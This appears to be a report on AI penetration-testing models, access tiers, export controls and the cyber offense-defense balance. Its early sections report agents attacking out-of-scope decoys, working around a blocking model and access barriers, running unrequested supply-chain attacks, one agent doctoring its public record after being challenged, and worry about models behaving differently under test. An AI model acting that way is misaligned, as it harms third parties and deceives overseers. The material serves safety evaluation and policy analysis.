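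Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exploited the out-of-scope decoy system in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Atom Heart Magazine reports a rate of 49.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never attacked the decoy.

Other figures for Sol differ slightly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes 48% from the launch announcement. The settings probably varied, but Sol attacked the decoy about half the time in each.

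The improvement from Sol to GPT-6 Cyber is far too large to be luck, but the drop from 0.07% to zero with safety instructions might be. A single breach in about 1,400 runs would produce a rate of 0.07%. If OpenAI ran the test another 1,400 times with safety instructions, a model with the same underlying rate would have about a 37% chance of no breaches. The zero could therefore mean that the instructions help a great deal or that they make no difference.

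### A different test reverses the ranking

GPT-6 Astra, the parent of GPT-6 Cyber, also scored zero on the honeypot test. But on September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that the real target will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, and Sol in 6.3%. The rates come from a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

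The table sets this result beside three tests from OpenAI's system card, all at maximum reasoning effort.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a second model that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier in office tasks | 64% | 19% |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

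Astra looks much better than Sol in the first three rows and much worse in the last. Ability may explain part of the reversal. AISI's rates count only completed attacks, so a weaker model can score well by attempting attacks and failing. Training may also have taught Astra to leave test infrastructure alone without teaching it to do the same for open-source maintainers. Either way, a client can't infer from one good score that an agent will respect whatever boundary the client sets.

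Socket criticized OpenAI for omitting the outside findings of simulated attacks and fake identities from its launch announcement. The findings did appear in the system card, where a hurried buyer is less likely to see them.

### Why test rates may not carry over to live work

The honeypot test probably exaggerates the danger in some respects. OpenAI chose extremely hard or impossible problems, and UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward solutions that break the rules. Most client networks have an easier way in. OpenAI also ran the test without the safeguards customers would normally have around the model.

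Anthropic's review found three cases in more than 141,000 runs, or about 0.002%. GPT-6 Cyber's rate in the honeypot runs was 35 times as high, but that gap doesn't measure the difference in safety between the models. Every honeypot run contained a decoy, whereas most of Anthropic's runs presumably gave the agent no route to a real system.

In other respects the test may be too easy. It contained only two planted services, as OpenAI points out, while a real company's network connects to suppliers, cloud providers and employees' personal accounts. The Vanguard USA relays a report that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation built to mimic the Hugging Face incident. If that simulation resembled the honeypot test, the 0.07% would be weaker evidence of how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI says it built no such training environments for Astra, so Astra's zero is better evidence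 on this point.

The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI remains concerned that a model could detect a test and change its behavior. A model that behaves well only when observed would have a lower breach rate in the test than on a client's network. Mistaking a real system for a test is also dangerous. At Irregular, a model attacked a real website because it thought the site was fictional, and AISI could not establish when its agents realized they were dealing with real people. Training a model to act as though everything might be real would help with both problems, but it could also make the model too cautious to finish an authorized test.

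A vendor that tests 500 customers every week performs 26,000 tests a year. If the honeypot rates applied to those tests, GPT-6 Cyber would go outside its authorized scope about 18 times and GPT-5.6 Cyber more than 1,400 times.

### Limits a client can require

If the insurance company hires a firm that tests with an autonomous agent, the most useful protection is a network limit, such as a firewall that the agent can't alter and that allows connections only to approved addresses. The firm can install the agent's tools beforehand, so the agent doesn't need the open internet. AISI is now building finer network controls into its ranges. It kept internet access off for Zero Energy, so the misconfigured router there exposed only simulated machines. OpenAI paused training of its strongest models in September after further incidents and resumed in October with the models cut off from the internet,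 according to The Insider.

OpenAI's list of approved addresses for GPT-6 Cyber restricts where customers can connect from, not what the agent can attack.

A person needs to check the approved list. A list of names would not have helped at Irregular, where the name was the problem, so the client should confirm each address and show that it controls the machine behind it. The list should also specify which actions are allowed, because an agent that stays on the right server can still delete the claims database, and a firewall won't stop it. An opinion piece in TechRadar argues that a model should never decide its own authority and that a separate system with fixed rules should approve its actions. That seems right for actions that are destructive or hard to reverse. Safety instructions are worth including, but they work only if the model follows them.

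Before the test, the client and the firm should agree on stop conditions. The agent might have to halt if it finds another company's password, reaches a machine that isn't on the list, or fails at the same task for several hours. Someone must also be able to cut it off immediately. TechRadar considers a plan inadequate if revoking access takes several teams and a support ticket. AISI contained its incident within an hour of discovery, but the agents had begun leaving their scope three days earlier. AISI was not monitoring the runs live, so they were caught only when general security monitoring eventually detected them. It is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

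The firm should store its logs where the agent can't change them. In AISI's incident, an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged it. SC Media recommends a dated record of each run that includes the version of the test environment, the network rules in force, the target list and the model's safeguards. With this record, if the firm discovers a fault months later, it can tell which clients' tests were affected.

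Ordinary contracts require notification when something goes wrong in the client's own test. SC Media's commentary would extend this to any serious fault in an environment the client's test used, even if the fault was found during another client's test. This would have mattered at Irregular, where one faulty scenario affected several customers. Organizations outside the test need notification too, since two of those in Anthropic's review did not know anything had happened.

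OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Cyber cannot replace these limits, because it can only compare the agent's actions with whatever scope the user entered.

### Who answers for a breach

Criminal law only partly addresses these cases. A firm whose agent accessed an unauthorized system without the firm's knowledge may not have committed the basic British offense, which requires knowing that the access is unauthorized. The owner of the damaged system would still want someone to pay for the repairs.

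Commentators assign the main duty to different parties. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that OpenAI "screwed up really badly" and that AI companies need much better security. He thinks they should test their models' cyber abilities even more than outside evaluators do. The TechRadar piece recommends that the customer name one person to be responsible for the agent's access, with the power to revoke it without convening a committee.

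Both can be right because each party controls something different. If the insurance company lists an address that belongs to its neighbor, it should share responsibility with the testing firm that failed to check. If the firm leaves internet access open, the fault is mainly the firm's. If the model attacks an unlisted system despite clear instructions and reasonable limits, the developer bears some responsibility, especially if its own tests had revealed the tendency and it withheld the results. Publishing the results shifts some of that responsibility to customers. A firm that runs GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards could foresee a breach if it knew that the model attacked a decoy in about half of OpenAI's hardest tests.

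An outside victim has no contract with any of them and can't tell whose part failed. The organization running the agent should therefore compensate the victim first and then recover its losses from the others. It decided to run the test, it holds the logs and it could have stopped the agent. But a four-person firm might be unable to pay for damage to a company the size of Hugging Face, so a client should ask before the test begins whether the firm's insurance covers its agent's actions.

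## Export controls on intrusion software and other ways to separate users

Governments tried to keep hacking tools from dangerous buyers years before AI developers set up access tiers. In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control for export, added tools for computer intrusion to its list. The new entries covered penetration testing products and seemed to cover much of the information researchers share about software flaws. In 2017, the members agreed on exemptions for sharing this information. The United States did not put its version of the control into force until 2022.

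### What the 2013 control covered

The Wassenaar list binds companies only through each member country's own export law, which usually requires sellers to get a license.

A program must meet two conditions to count as "intrusion software." First, it must be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as sandboxes. Second, it must either extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

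The exploit that the insurance company's tester used on the upload page made the server run her instructions, so it meets the second part of the definition. If she had also rewritten it to evade the company's antivirus program, it would have met the first part too, and both her exploit and the criminal's identical copy would have counted as intrusion software.

However, the control covers products for generating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017), a set of slides by officials from member countries, gives two reasons for excluding the software itself. Every instance of intrusion software is different, and controlling it could have turned any infected computer into a potential export violation. AI capability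 thresholds similarly apply to the model that writes exploits rather than to each exploit. The digital rights group Access Now thought people understood the control so poorly partly because the definition was separate from the controlled items.

A commercial penetration testing product may build an exploit, get it past antivirus software and send it commands, which is what the control describes. The slides list penetration testing software as controlled, along with malware toolkits sold to police, but list malware samples, bug bounty reports and open-source penetration testing software as not controlled. The open-source tools are exempt because Wassenaar excludes software that anyone may pass on without restriction. A vendor could therefore need a license to sell its product to a foreign bank, even though the bank could download a free tool with similar functions.

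The control covered the sharing of flaws because it applied to "technology", which in export law includes technical information. A researcher who explains to a foreign browser maker how to get past its sandbox is arguably exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) observe in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the control was implicitly about vulnerabilities and exploits, which governments had not regulated before.

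### The American draft of 2015

In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, published a draft rule in the Federal Register to apply the control. BIS read the control broadly in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The draft covered penetration testing products that use intrusion software to identify vulnerabilities, and it counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities and their exploitation as controlled technology.

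Exporters would have needed a license for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS would have looked favorably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to close commercial partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would normally have refused licenses for products that had or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). It would have decided other applications case by case.

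These conditions sorted buyers by country and by their relationship to the seller. Knowing a buyer's country does little to establish whether the owner of a particular network has agreed to a test. The presumption against zero-days would also have required vendors to explain how their products ruled out such exploits, which would have been very difficult for a vendor whose product lets testers add their own.

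The draft also raised the problem of "deemed exports", which occur when someone shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. A security team in Chicago with Indian and German members might have needed licenses to discuss an exploit in its own office.

BIS acknowledged that it did not know what the rule's impact would be, and asked whether it would harm legitimate vulnerability research. It received 264 comments. Security companies and researchers objected strongly, and Google warned that it might have to request thousands of licenses. BIS estimated that an application took 58 minutes to prepare, so 1,000 applications would have taken about 967 hours. The wait for a license would have been a bigger problem, because a researcher who found a serious flaw in a foreign product would have had to leave its users exposed until the license arrived. BIS never finalized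 the draft, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate.

### Exceptions for disclosure, incident response and authorized exports

In December 2017, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the control on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

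Both exemptions depend on the recipient and the purpose. A researcher is exempt when she sends an explanation of a browser flaw to the browser's maker, but not when she sells it to a broker. Because the exemptions cover technology and not tools, they did little to help vendors of penetration testing products.

The members also exempted some software that delivers updates, provided it runs only with the authorization of the system's owner or administrator. This was a rare case in which they wrote the owner's consent into the control itself.

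BIS published a new American rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. It created a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, a standing permission to export without applying for a license. The exception covers most destinations but excludes many government customers in countries under tighter control. Private customers in some of those countries, including China, can qualify if they are banks, insurers, medical institutions or subsidiaries of American companies. A Chinese counterpart of the hypothetical insurance company could therefore buy an American penetration testing product without the vendor applying for a license.

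An exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the product on a system without permission from the owner, operator or administrator. Consent therefore matters under the American rule, but only through the seller's knowledge at the time of export. A vendor that sells a product to a testing firm can't know which networks the firm will attack months later.

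### What the comparison with AI shows

The Wassenaar control and AI capability thresholds are both based on what a technology can do, so they cover defenders too and need exceptions for particular users and purposes. The control's history suggests that an exception for vulnerability disclosure is much easier to write than one for penetration testing. Disclosure has an identifiable recipient, the software's maintainer, who has an obvious reason to want the information. A penetration test is legitimate because of an agreement between the tester and the client, which neither an exporter nor an AI developer normally sees.

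The export control is narrower than a threshold in one respect, because it covers only products specially designed or modified for use with intrusion software. That description fits a general AI model poorly, though it better fits a model specially trained in exploit development, such as GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds have no such condition, so a model built mainly for ordinary office work can reach them.

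The comparison fails after delivery, because an exporter usually can't see what a buyer does with a program or stop the buyer from passing it on. The developer of a hosted model keeps the model on its own servers. Under OpenAI's April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company can respond to increased risk by blocking more requests, reducing a user's quota, requiring a fresh login, moving the user to a lower tier or ending access.

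A developer can also cut off every user of a hosted model at once, as Anthropic did in June when US export controls led it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No government could have recalled a program from its buyers so quickly. But defenders lost access along with everyone else, so an excessive restriction on a hosted model takes effect just as quickly.

Because a developer can close an account it approved by mistake, it can reasonably admit users on weaker evidence than an exporter would need. But an approved user can copy an exploit out of the conversation and keep it after losing the account. An open-weight model is much closer to exported software. If the developer let anyone redistribute the model freely, Wassenaar's exemption for publicly available software might free it from export controls entirely. That exemption makes sense for tools that everyone already has, but here it would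 leave the models that are hardest to take back under the weakest controls.

### Differential access

Proposals for AI would use this continuing control to favor defenders. In a 2025 report, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out one approach, which it calls differential access. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes the strategy as promoting adoption among defenders while limiting access to capabilities that could threaten national security. IAPS objected in the 2025 report that developers often restricted a capability because it could be misused, without considering whether important defenders could use it safely.

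IAPS proposed three approaches, which developers can mix:

| Approach | When it applies | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | The model's cyber abilities are modest, or open models already match them | Everyone, or particular defenders whom the developer encourages with early access or funding |
| Manage Access | Misuse is a medium or higher risk, but many defenders could benefit | Defenders who pass identity checks, with limits on individual functions |
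| Deny by Default | The model could give attackers abilities comparable to those of a nation-state | A few thoroughly vetted defenders under continuous monitoring, or in the extreme case only developers and governments |

A developer first assesses the model, decides what it wants to protect, and then rates possible users on their maturity, meaning how securely they can use the model, and on how much the wider world depends on them. A large cloud company scores high on both. A rural hospital may be essential to its region but have nobody who could operate the model safely.

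These ratings verify an organization's general fitness but don't establish that it has permission to attack a particular system. Developers make most of the decisions, and the ratings leave out organizations with weak security teams and few people depending on them, such as small businesses. A patient criminal could build a firm that looks mature, though faking a role in running a national telephone network would be harder.

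One of IAPS's example schemes offers help to organizations that could never qualify for access themselves. A single operator, possibly a government, keeps a very capable model to itself and uses it to run advanced penetration tests for others. The rural hospital would receive the results without holding an account. An impostor would have little chance of directing the model, but could still try to order a test of somebody else's network. The operator would need enough staff to serve thousands of hospitals, and a government that held the best offensive model might also want to use it for espionage.

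IAPS has since argued for a larger government role. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* credits Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access program with broad benefits, but finds that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. It also notes that developers lack the government's access to classified threat intelligence. In a 2026 follow-up in Lawfare, contributors to the 2025 report complained that neither program's developer had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organizations that needed it most. The criticism is fair for small hospitals, which need someone to install patches at least as much as they need access to the models.

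### OpenAI's two plans

OpenAI, which sells access to its models, argued in its April plan against confining strong models to a very small number of partners. It wanted to give trusted defenders wider access, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more capable or permissive models. It proposed access tiers based on identity, use case, security posture and defensive impact, and later built its Daybreak program along similar lines.

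The first three criteria concern whether a user is honest and careful. Defensive impact concerns how many people the user's work could protect, and OpenAI said it would give priority to companies that could protect thousands or millions. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce model, but a four-person testing firm will rank low however trustworthy it is. OpenAI decides who qualifies, although it wants governments to help identify the most important sectors and uses.

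OpenAI planned to reach small hospitals, schools and water utilities through intermediaries such as security vendors and managed security providers. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* points out that this moves more of the oversight risk onto the intermediaries. It cites a report in which the security company Guardz found that abuse of remote-management tools was the largest threat campaign on endpoints. Managed service providers rely on such tools to reach many clients' machines. An attacker who takes over one provider could gain an approved model account and a list of networks to use it on.

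On October 21, 2026, OpenAI published a second plan, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong offensive abilities become widely available. OpenAI urged governments to require developers, companies that host models or build products on them, and users to secure the systems they control.

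This proposal relies more on verifying the security of systems than the honesty of users, and it would give governments a larger role in setting the rules. The duty on hosts usefully adds to the access programs, because a company that rents out computers to run open-weight models could notice an attack in progress. However, criminals with their own hardware wouldn't need a host, and small hosts might struggle to meet requirements written for large cloud companies.

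The blueprint also draws on the Hugging Face break-in, which no check on customers would have prevented.

### The American cyber tests

The US government has started to measure frontier models itself, though this has little direct effect on who can use them. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework in August for testing models' offensive abilities before release, and that developers can decline to take part.

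The framework follows an executive order of June 2. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, the order directs the NSA and CISA to determine in classified settings when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The order also asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Neither account describes any role for the tests in approving customers, so a test result can't get a penetration tester into a program, and a poor result would not by itself exclude her.

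The tests could still affect her indirectly. A developer might delay a release while the government examines the model, or use the findings to justify a stricter tier. The government could also rely on those findings to restrict a model by other means.

Another part of the same order could matter more to small defenders because it pushes for defensive AI to reach rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These are among the organizations that companies have found hardest to serve through their programs.

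### Accrediting testers

A developer could rely on a government or professional body to vet testers. Britain's NCSC already approves companies to carry out penetration tests for government bodies and critical infrastructure, under a scheme called CHECK. Anthropic accepts CREST accreditation as one form of evidence from testing firms, but still makes its own decision.

Under a broader scheme, an accrediting body could check a tester's skills, identity and record, and give her a credential that every developer accepted. She would apply once instead of separately to Anthropic, OpenAI and any company that later released a strong model. The accrediting body would have no product competing with hers, and could hear appeals. If she misused one developer's model, the body could suspend her access to all developers' models.

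But with a shared credential, an impostor who deceived the accrediting body once could enter every program, whereas today he has to deceive each developer separately. The scheme would also leave out newcomers who had not yet passed the examinations, and possibly skilled researchers in countries without a recognized body. The proposed British research defense, which would protect only accredited researchers, similarly risks excluding people who find flaws outside formal employment. A provisional grade could reduce this exclusion by letting newcomers work on practice networks or under an accredited colleague's supervision.

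Accreditation shows that a tester is competent and has something to lose. It can't show that the insurance company hired her.

### Proving control of the target

The most direct way to establish consent is to ask the target's owner. Web certificates offer a working model. Before issuing one for a website, the issuer commonly asks the applicant to place a random code on the site or in its domain records, which someone who doesn't control the site should be unable to do.

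An AI developer could adapt this for penetration tests. The insurance company would place a code from the developer on each system in scope and sign a short electronic permission naming the testing firm, the permitted actions and an end date. The developer would check the codes before the test, and a gateway would stop the agent from connecting to anything else. A red team that wanted to surprise the defenders could keep the permission private.

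OpenAI has built part of such a system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes Daybreak Red Team, an early-access service whose agents test web applications. OpenAI says isolated environments and Guardian review, an automated or human check, control which applications and endpoints the agents can reach.

 Limiting an agent to chosen endpoints keeps it within the customer's scope, but the customer must also have had the right to choose them.

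The method works best when the developer runs the agent. If a tester calls the model through an API and runs its commands from her own laptop, the developer sees only text and has no gateway to block connections. The developer could refuse to help with live attacks outside its own environment, but testers who must work inside a client's building would then lose much of the benefit.

Ownership can also be complicated. The insurance company may control its website while a hosting company owns the server, which other businesses also use. Old equipment, such as a printer or a door controller, may have nowhere to put a code. Small organizations that don't know what they own would struggle most, and they often have the largest number of forgotten machines.

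The table shows how four kinds of attacker would fare, assuming that the developer runs the agent and enforces the approved list.

| Attacker | Vetting by the developer | Accreditation | Proof of target control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal who sets up or buys a testing firm | May pass with enough time and money | May pass by hiring qualified staff | Can't reach targets whose owners have not agreed |
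| Thief with an approved tester's account | Passes until someone notices | Passes until someone notices | Can reach only the targets approved for that account |
| Approved tester who attacks a stranger | Passes but leaves a record | Passes but could lose the credential everywhere | Can't reach the stranger's systems |
| Intruder who already controls one of the target's machines | Needs an approved account | Needs an accredited identity | May pass for that machine |

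The last row is a reason to demand proof for each machine, or proof from an administrator whose identity the developer has confirmed separately. Otherwise, the criminal who broke into the insurance company's web server could place a code there and ask the agent to find a way to the claims database.

Requiring proof of control also doesn't prevent misuse when the work has no live target. A researcher writing an exploit for the Linux kernel can test it on her own computer, which she can easily prove she controls, and then use it against anyone. The AI developer therefore has to rely on what it knows about her. If a user wants to attack a live network, the developer could also require the owner's permission, which an honest tester should already have in writing.

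## Whether restricting access helps defenders or attackers

An access program can keep a capable model from attackers only until they can get an equally good one elsewhere, most likely an open-weight model. Restriction helps defenders if they repair their systems during this delay, but harms them if too many of them also go without the model. AISI and others have measured how long the delay lasts. There is much weaker evidence about what attackers do in the meantime and how much the excluded defenders lose.

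### Measuring the offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) ties each balance to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so cybersecurity has many balances. A new tool might make it easier to steal insurance claims without making it easier to shut down a power grid.

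One of their measures divides the defender's spending by the least an attacker must spend to reach a given level of success, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. If the hypothetical insurance company spends $300,000 a year on security and a criminal needs $100,000 for an even chance of reaching the claims database, the ratio is 3.

Once someone has found a flaw, time matters as much as money. If attackers start using the flaw 30 days after its discovery and a company installs a patch after 60, the company is exposed for 30 days. If it patches before attackers start, it isn't exposed. A capable model can speed up both sides and still increase exposure. If it lets attackers start 20 days sooner and the company patch 10 days sooner, the company is exposed for 40 days instead of 30.

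### More searching can favor attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe built a simple mathematical model of the search for zero-days. A program contains N flaws. Attackers find A of them and defenders find D, each at random, and attackers gain a zero-day whenever they find a flaw that defenders missed. Until one side has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is:

A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number.

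| Flaws found by each side | Expected zero-days for attackers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | About 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | About 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more to use. Past the halfway point, defenders have found so many flaws that attackers rarely find one they missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They applied it to automated searches years before language models could do them, and expected better tools to help attackers up to a point and defenders after it.

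Restricting access to a new model gives defenders a head start, but the advantage lasts only if they keep searching for flaws. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, which attackers and defenders find independently and at random. Each side has found 10 with older tools, and a new model lets its users find 50. If everyone gets the model, attackers can expect 25 zero-days, meaning flaws they have found and defenders have missed. If only defenders get it, attackers still have 10 flaws, of which defenders have missed about half, so they can expect 5 zero-days. Once attackers get a similar model and find 50 flaws themselves, they can expect 25 zero-days if defenders stopped at 50, but only 5 if defenders used the delay to reach 90.

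Random search is the model's least realistic assumption. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers were unlikely to have found any given flaw that a defender found, which would make defensive searching nearly pointless. The best study available to Garfinkel and Dafoe supported him but did not settle the question. AI searches may overlap more. When OpenAI searched the Linux kernel, other people already knew of 360 of the 948 flaws it exploited. Overlap favors defenders because an attacker who later runs a similar model will keep finding flaws that defenders have already fixed.

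That advantage depends on flaws being fixed. In the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as a defender finds it, but maintainers have yet to fix thousands of the flaws Anthropic has reported, and users still have to install each patch.

### Costs, mistakes and friction

In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a paper from the Georgetown research center CSET, Lohn (2025) considers the question of whether AI favors attackers or defenders too broad to answer. If AI made all cyber work cheaper, defenders would save more because they currently spend more, but attackers could launch more attacks. Those attacks might steal more data but cause fewer or shorter outages in critical systems. A companion paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do.

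Lohn is cautiously hopeful about defense if defenders can keep up with the discovery of new flaws. Defenders control the systems under attack, so they can slow intruders by limiting password attempts, throttling suspicious connections, or requiring a person to approve the deletion or encryption of important files. They can also run powerful agents on large servers, whereas intruders may have to limit their activity to avoid setting off an alert.

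Lohn argues that defenders' main weakness is their small margin for error. A bad patch can shut down a hospital's records system as thoroughly as an attack would, while a criminal whose exploit crashes a server loses only a few hours of work. He therefore wants AI developers to put more effort into making models reliable at routine tasks such as changing settings and writing patches.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is more pessimistic. It accepts that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but gives three reasons why this might change. The first is the same intolerance of mistakes. The second is the automation of whole attacks, a forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6.2 Astra has since largely fulfilled on a simulated network. The third is the cost of running the best models, because a defender has to search every system while an attacker can spend the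 same money on one promising area.

If CNAS is right about cost, many defenders admitted to an access program still couldn't afford to use the model everywhere they need it. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cost on Zero Energy suggests that a single company could afford regular searches of its own network. But finishing a run required only one way in, and a network's owner has to close every way in.

### How long attackers have to wait

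The case for restriction is that defenders can use the best models before attackers get anything comparable. Anthropic made this argument when it expanded Project Glasswing in June 2026. It expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. The more important date for defenders is when an equally capable model becomes available and nobody can monitor its use or withdraw it.

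AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that delay by finding which older closed model each new open-weight model matches. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

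The open-weight models were further behind on longer attacks. In The Last Ones, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at cyber tasks even at release, so its lag was probably longer. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI did not use special techniques to improve the open-weight models' results, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

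A later estimate is close to the top of that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on a cyber index from the research organization Epoch AI. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't establish that the lag has grown. Epoch AI puts the average lag across all abilities since January 2026 at four months, which suggests that cyber skills may take longer to copy than most.

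The lag could also change suddenly. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the open-weight Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models at writing exploits. In December, Peter Haigh of the NCSC predicted that open models would probably match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Astra was released in September, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would have open models matching it between January and April.

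Most defenders get less time than the full lag. The lag starts when the closed model comes out, but about 150 of Project Glasswing's 200 partners joined eight weeks after the launch. With a lag of four to seven months, they would have had roughly two to five months left to find flaws, write patches and get users to install them.

Attackers also save money by waiting. In AISI's figures, tasks that both models solved every time cost $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The same comparison gave $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro. These costs are based on advertised prices, and an attacker using stolen computing time might pay nothing.

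### What attackers use in the meantime

Opponents of tight restriction reply that attackers are already using AI. In its April plan, OpenAI argued that criminals would adopt whatever tools were available and that even mid-tier models gave them a useful advantage. The break-in at the hypothetical insurance company, for example, didn't require the best model. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through the first 11 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones before it stalled, and a criminal with some skill could take over from there.

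Open-weight models also rarely refuse. V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, mostly reverse engineering, but complied after a few more attempts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI.

The AI tools available to attackers are better documented than the ones they actually use. In the best-known case, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers used Claude, a hosted model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. It also says that in August 2026 suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services, so it benefits from alarm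 about such attacks. Expert Insights reports that Google disrupted the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI.

*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that by December, separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack. Neither account identifies the models involved, the most important detail for this question. If the attackers used hosted models, better vetting and filters might have stopped them. If they used open-weight models, those measures only limited how good their tools were.

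A count of known cases would probably exaggerate attackers' use of hosted models, because Anthropic can search its records for misuse but nobody can search the records of a model running on a criminal's computer. The FBI's view that attackers prefer models without safeguards is consistent with this, though the FBI doesn't say how many do.

Theft of a restricted model could end defenders' head start early. If someone stole the model's parameters a month after its release, attackers would be one month behind instead of four to seven, and verified defenders might barely have started patching.

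### Who goes without

In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 partners at the time, or at most 0.1% of that number. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given access to many more users, but the "thousands" of participants in OpenAI's Daybreak would still be only a few percent of Anthropic's estimate, and most of them can't use OpenAI's most permissive models.

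The developers' entry rules put independent researchers and new testing firms at a disadvantage, and access also depends on location. The 150 organizations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, so most countries had no organization in that group. OpenAI's plan for sharing access abroad refers to "trusted democratic allies". A bank in a poorer country that is not one of those allies may face the same attackers with worse tools and fewer specialists.

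These rules determine who is excluded, but the harm from exclusion depends on whether an organization could use the model. A small hospital that couldn't operate it would gain little directly from open release. The hospital depends on software vendors and security firms, so their access matters more. A four-person testing firm that could use the model immediately loses much more by being excluded.

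### A worked example

A simple example with invented numbers can show when the excluded defenders' losses outweigh the benefit of the head start. In it, a new model can find a batch of serious flaws, and defenders are exposed from the day attacks start until the day they patch.

Under open release, everyone gets the model on day 0. Attacks start on day 30 and all defenders patch by day 60, so each is exposed for 30 days.

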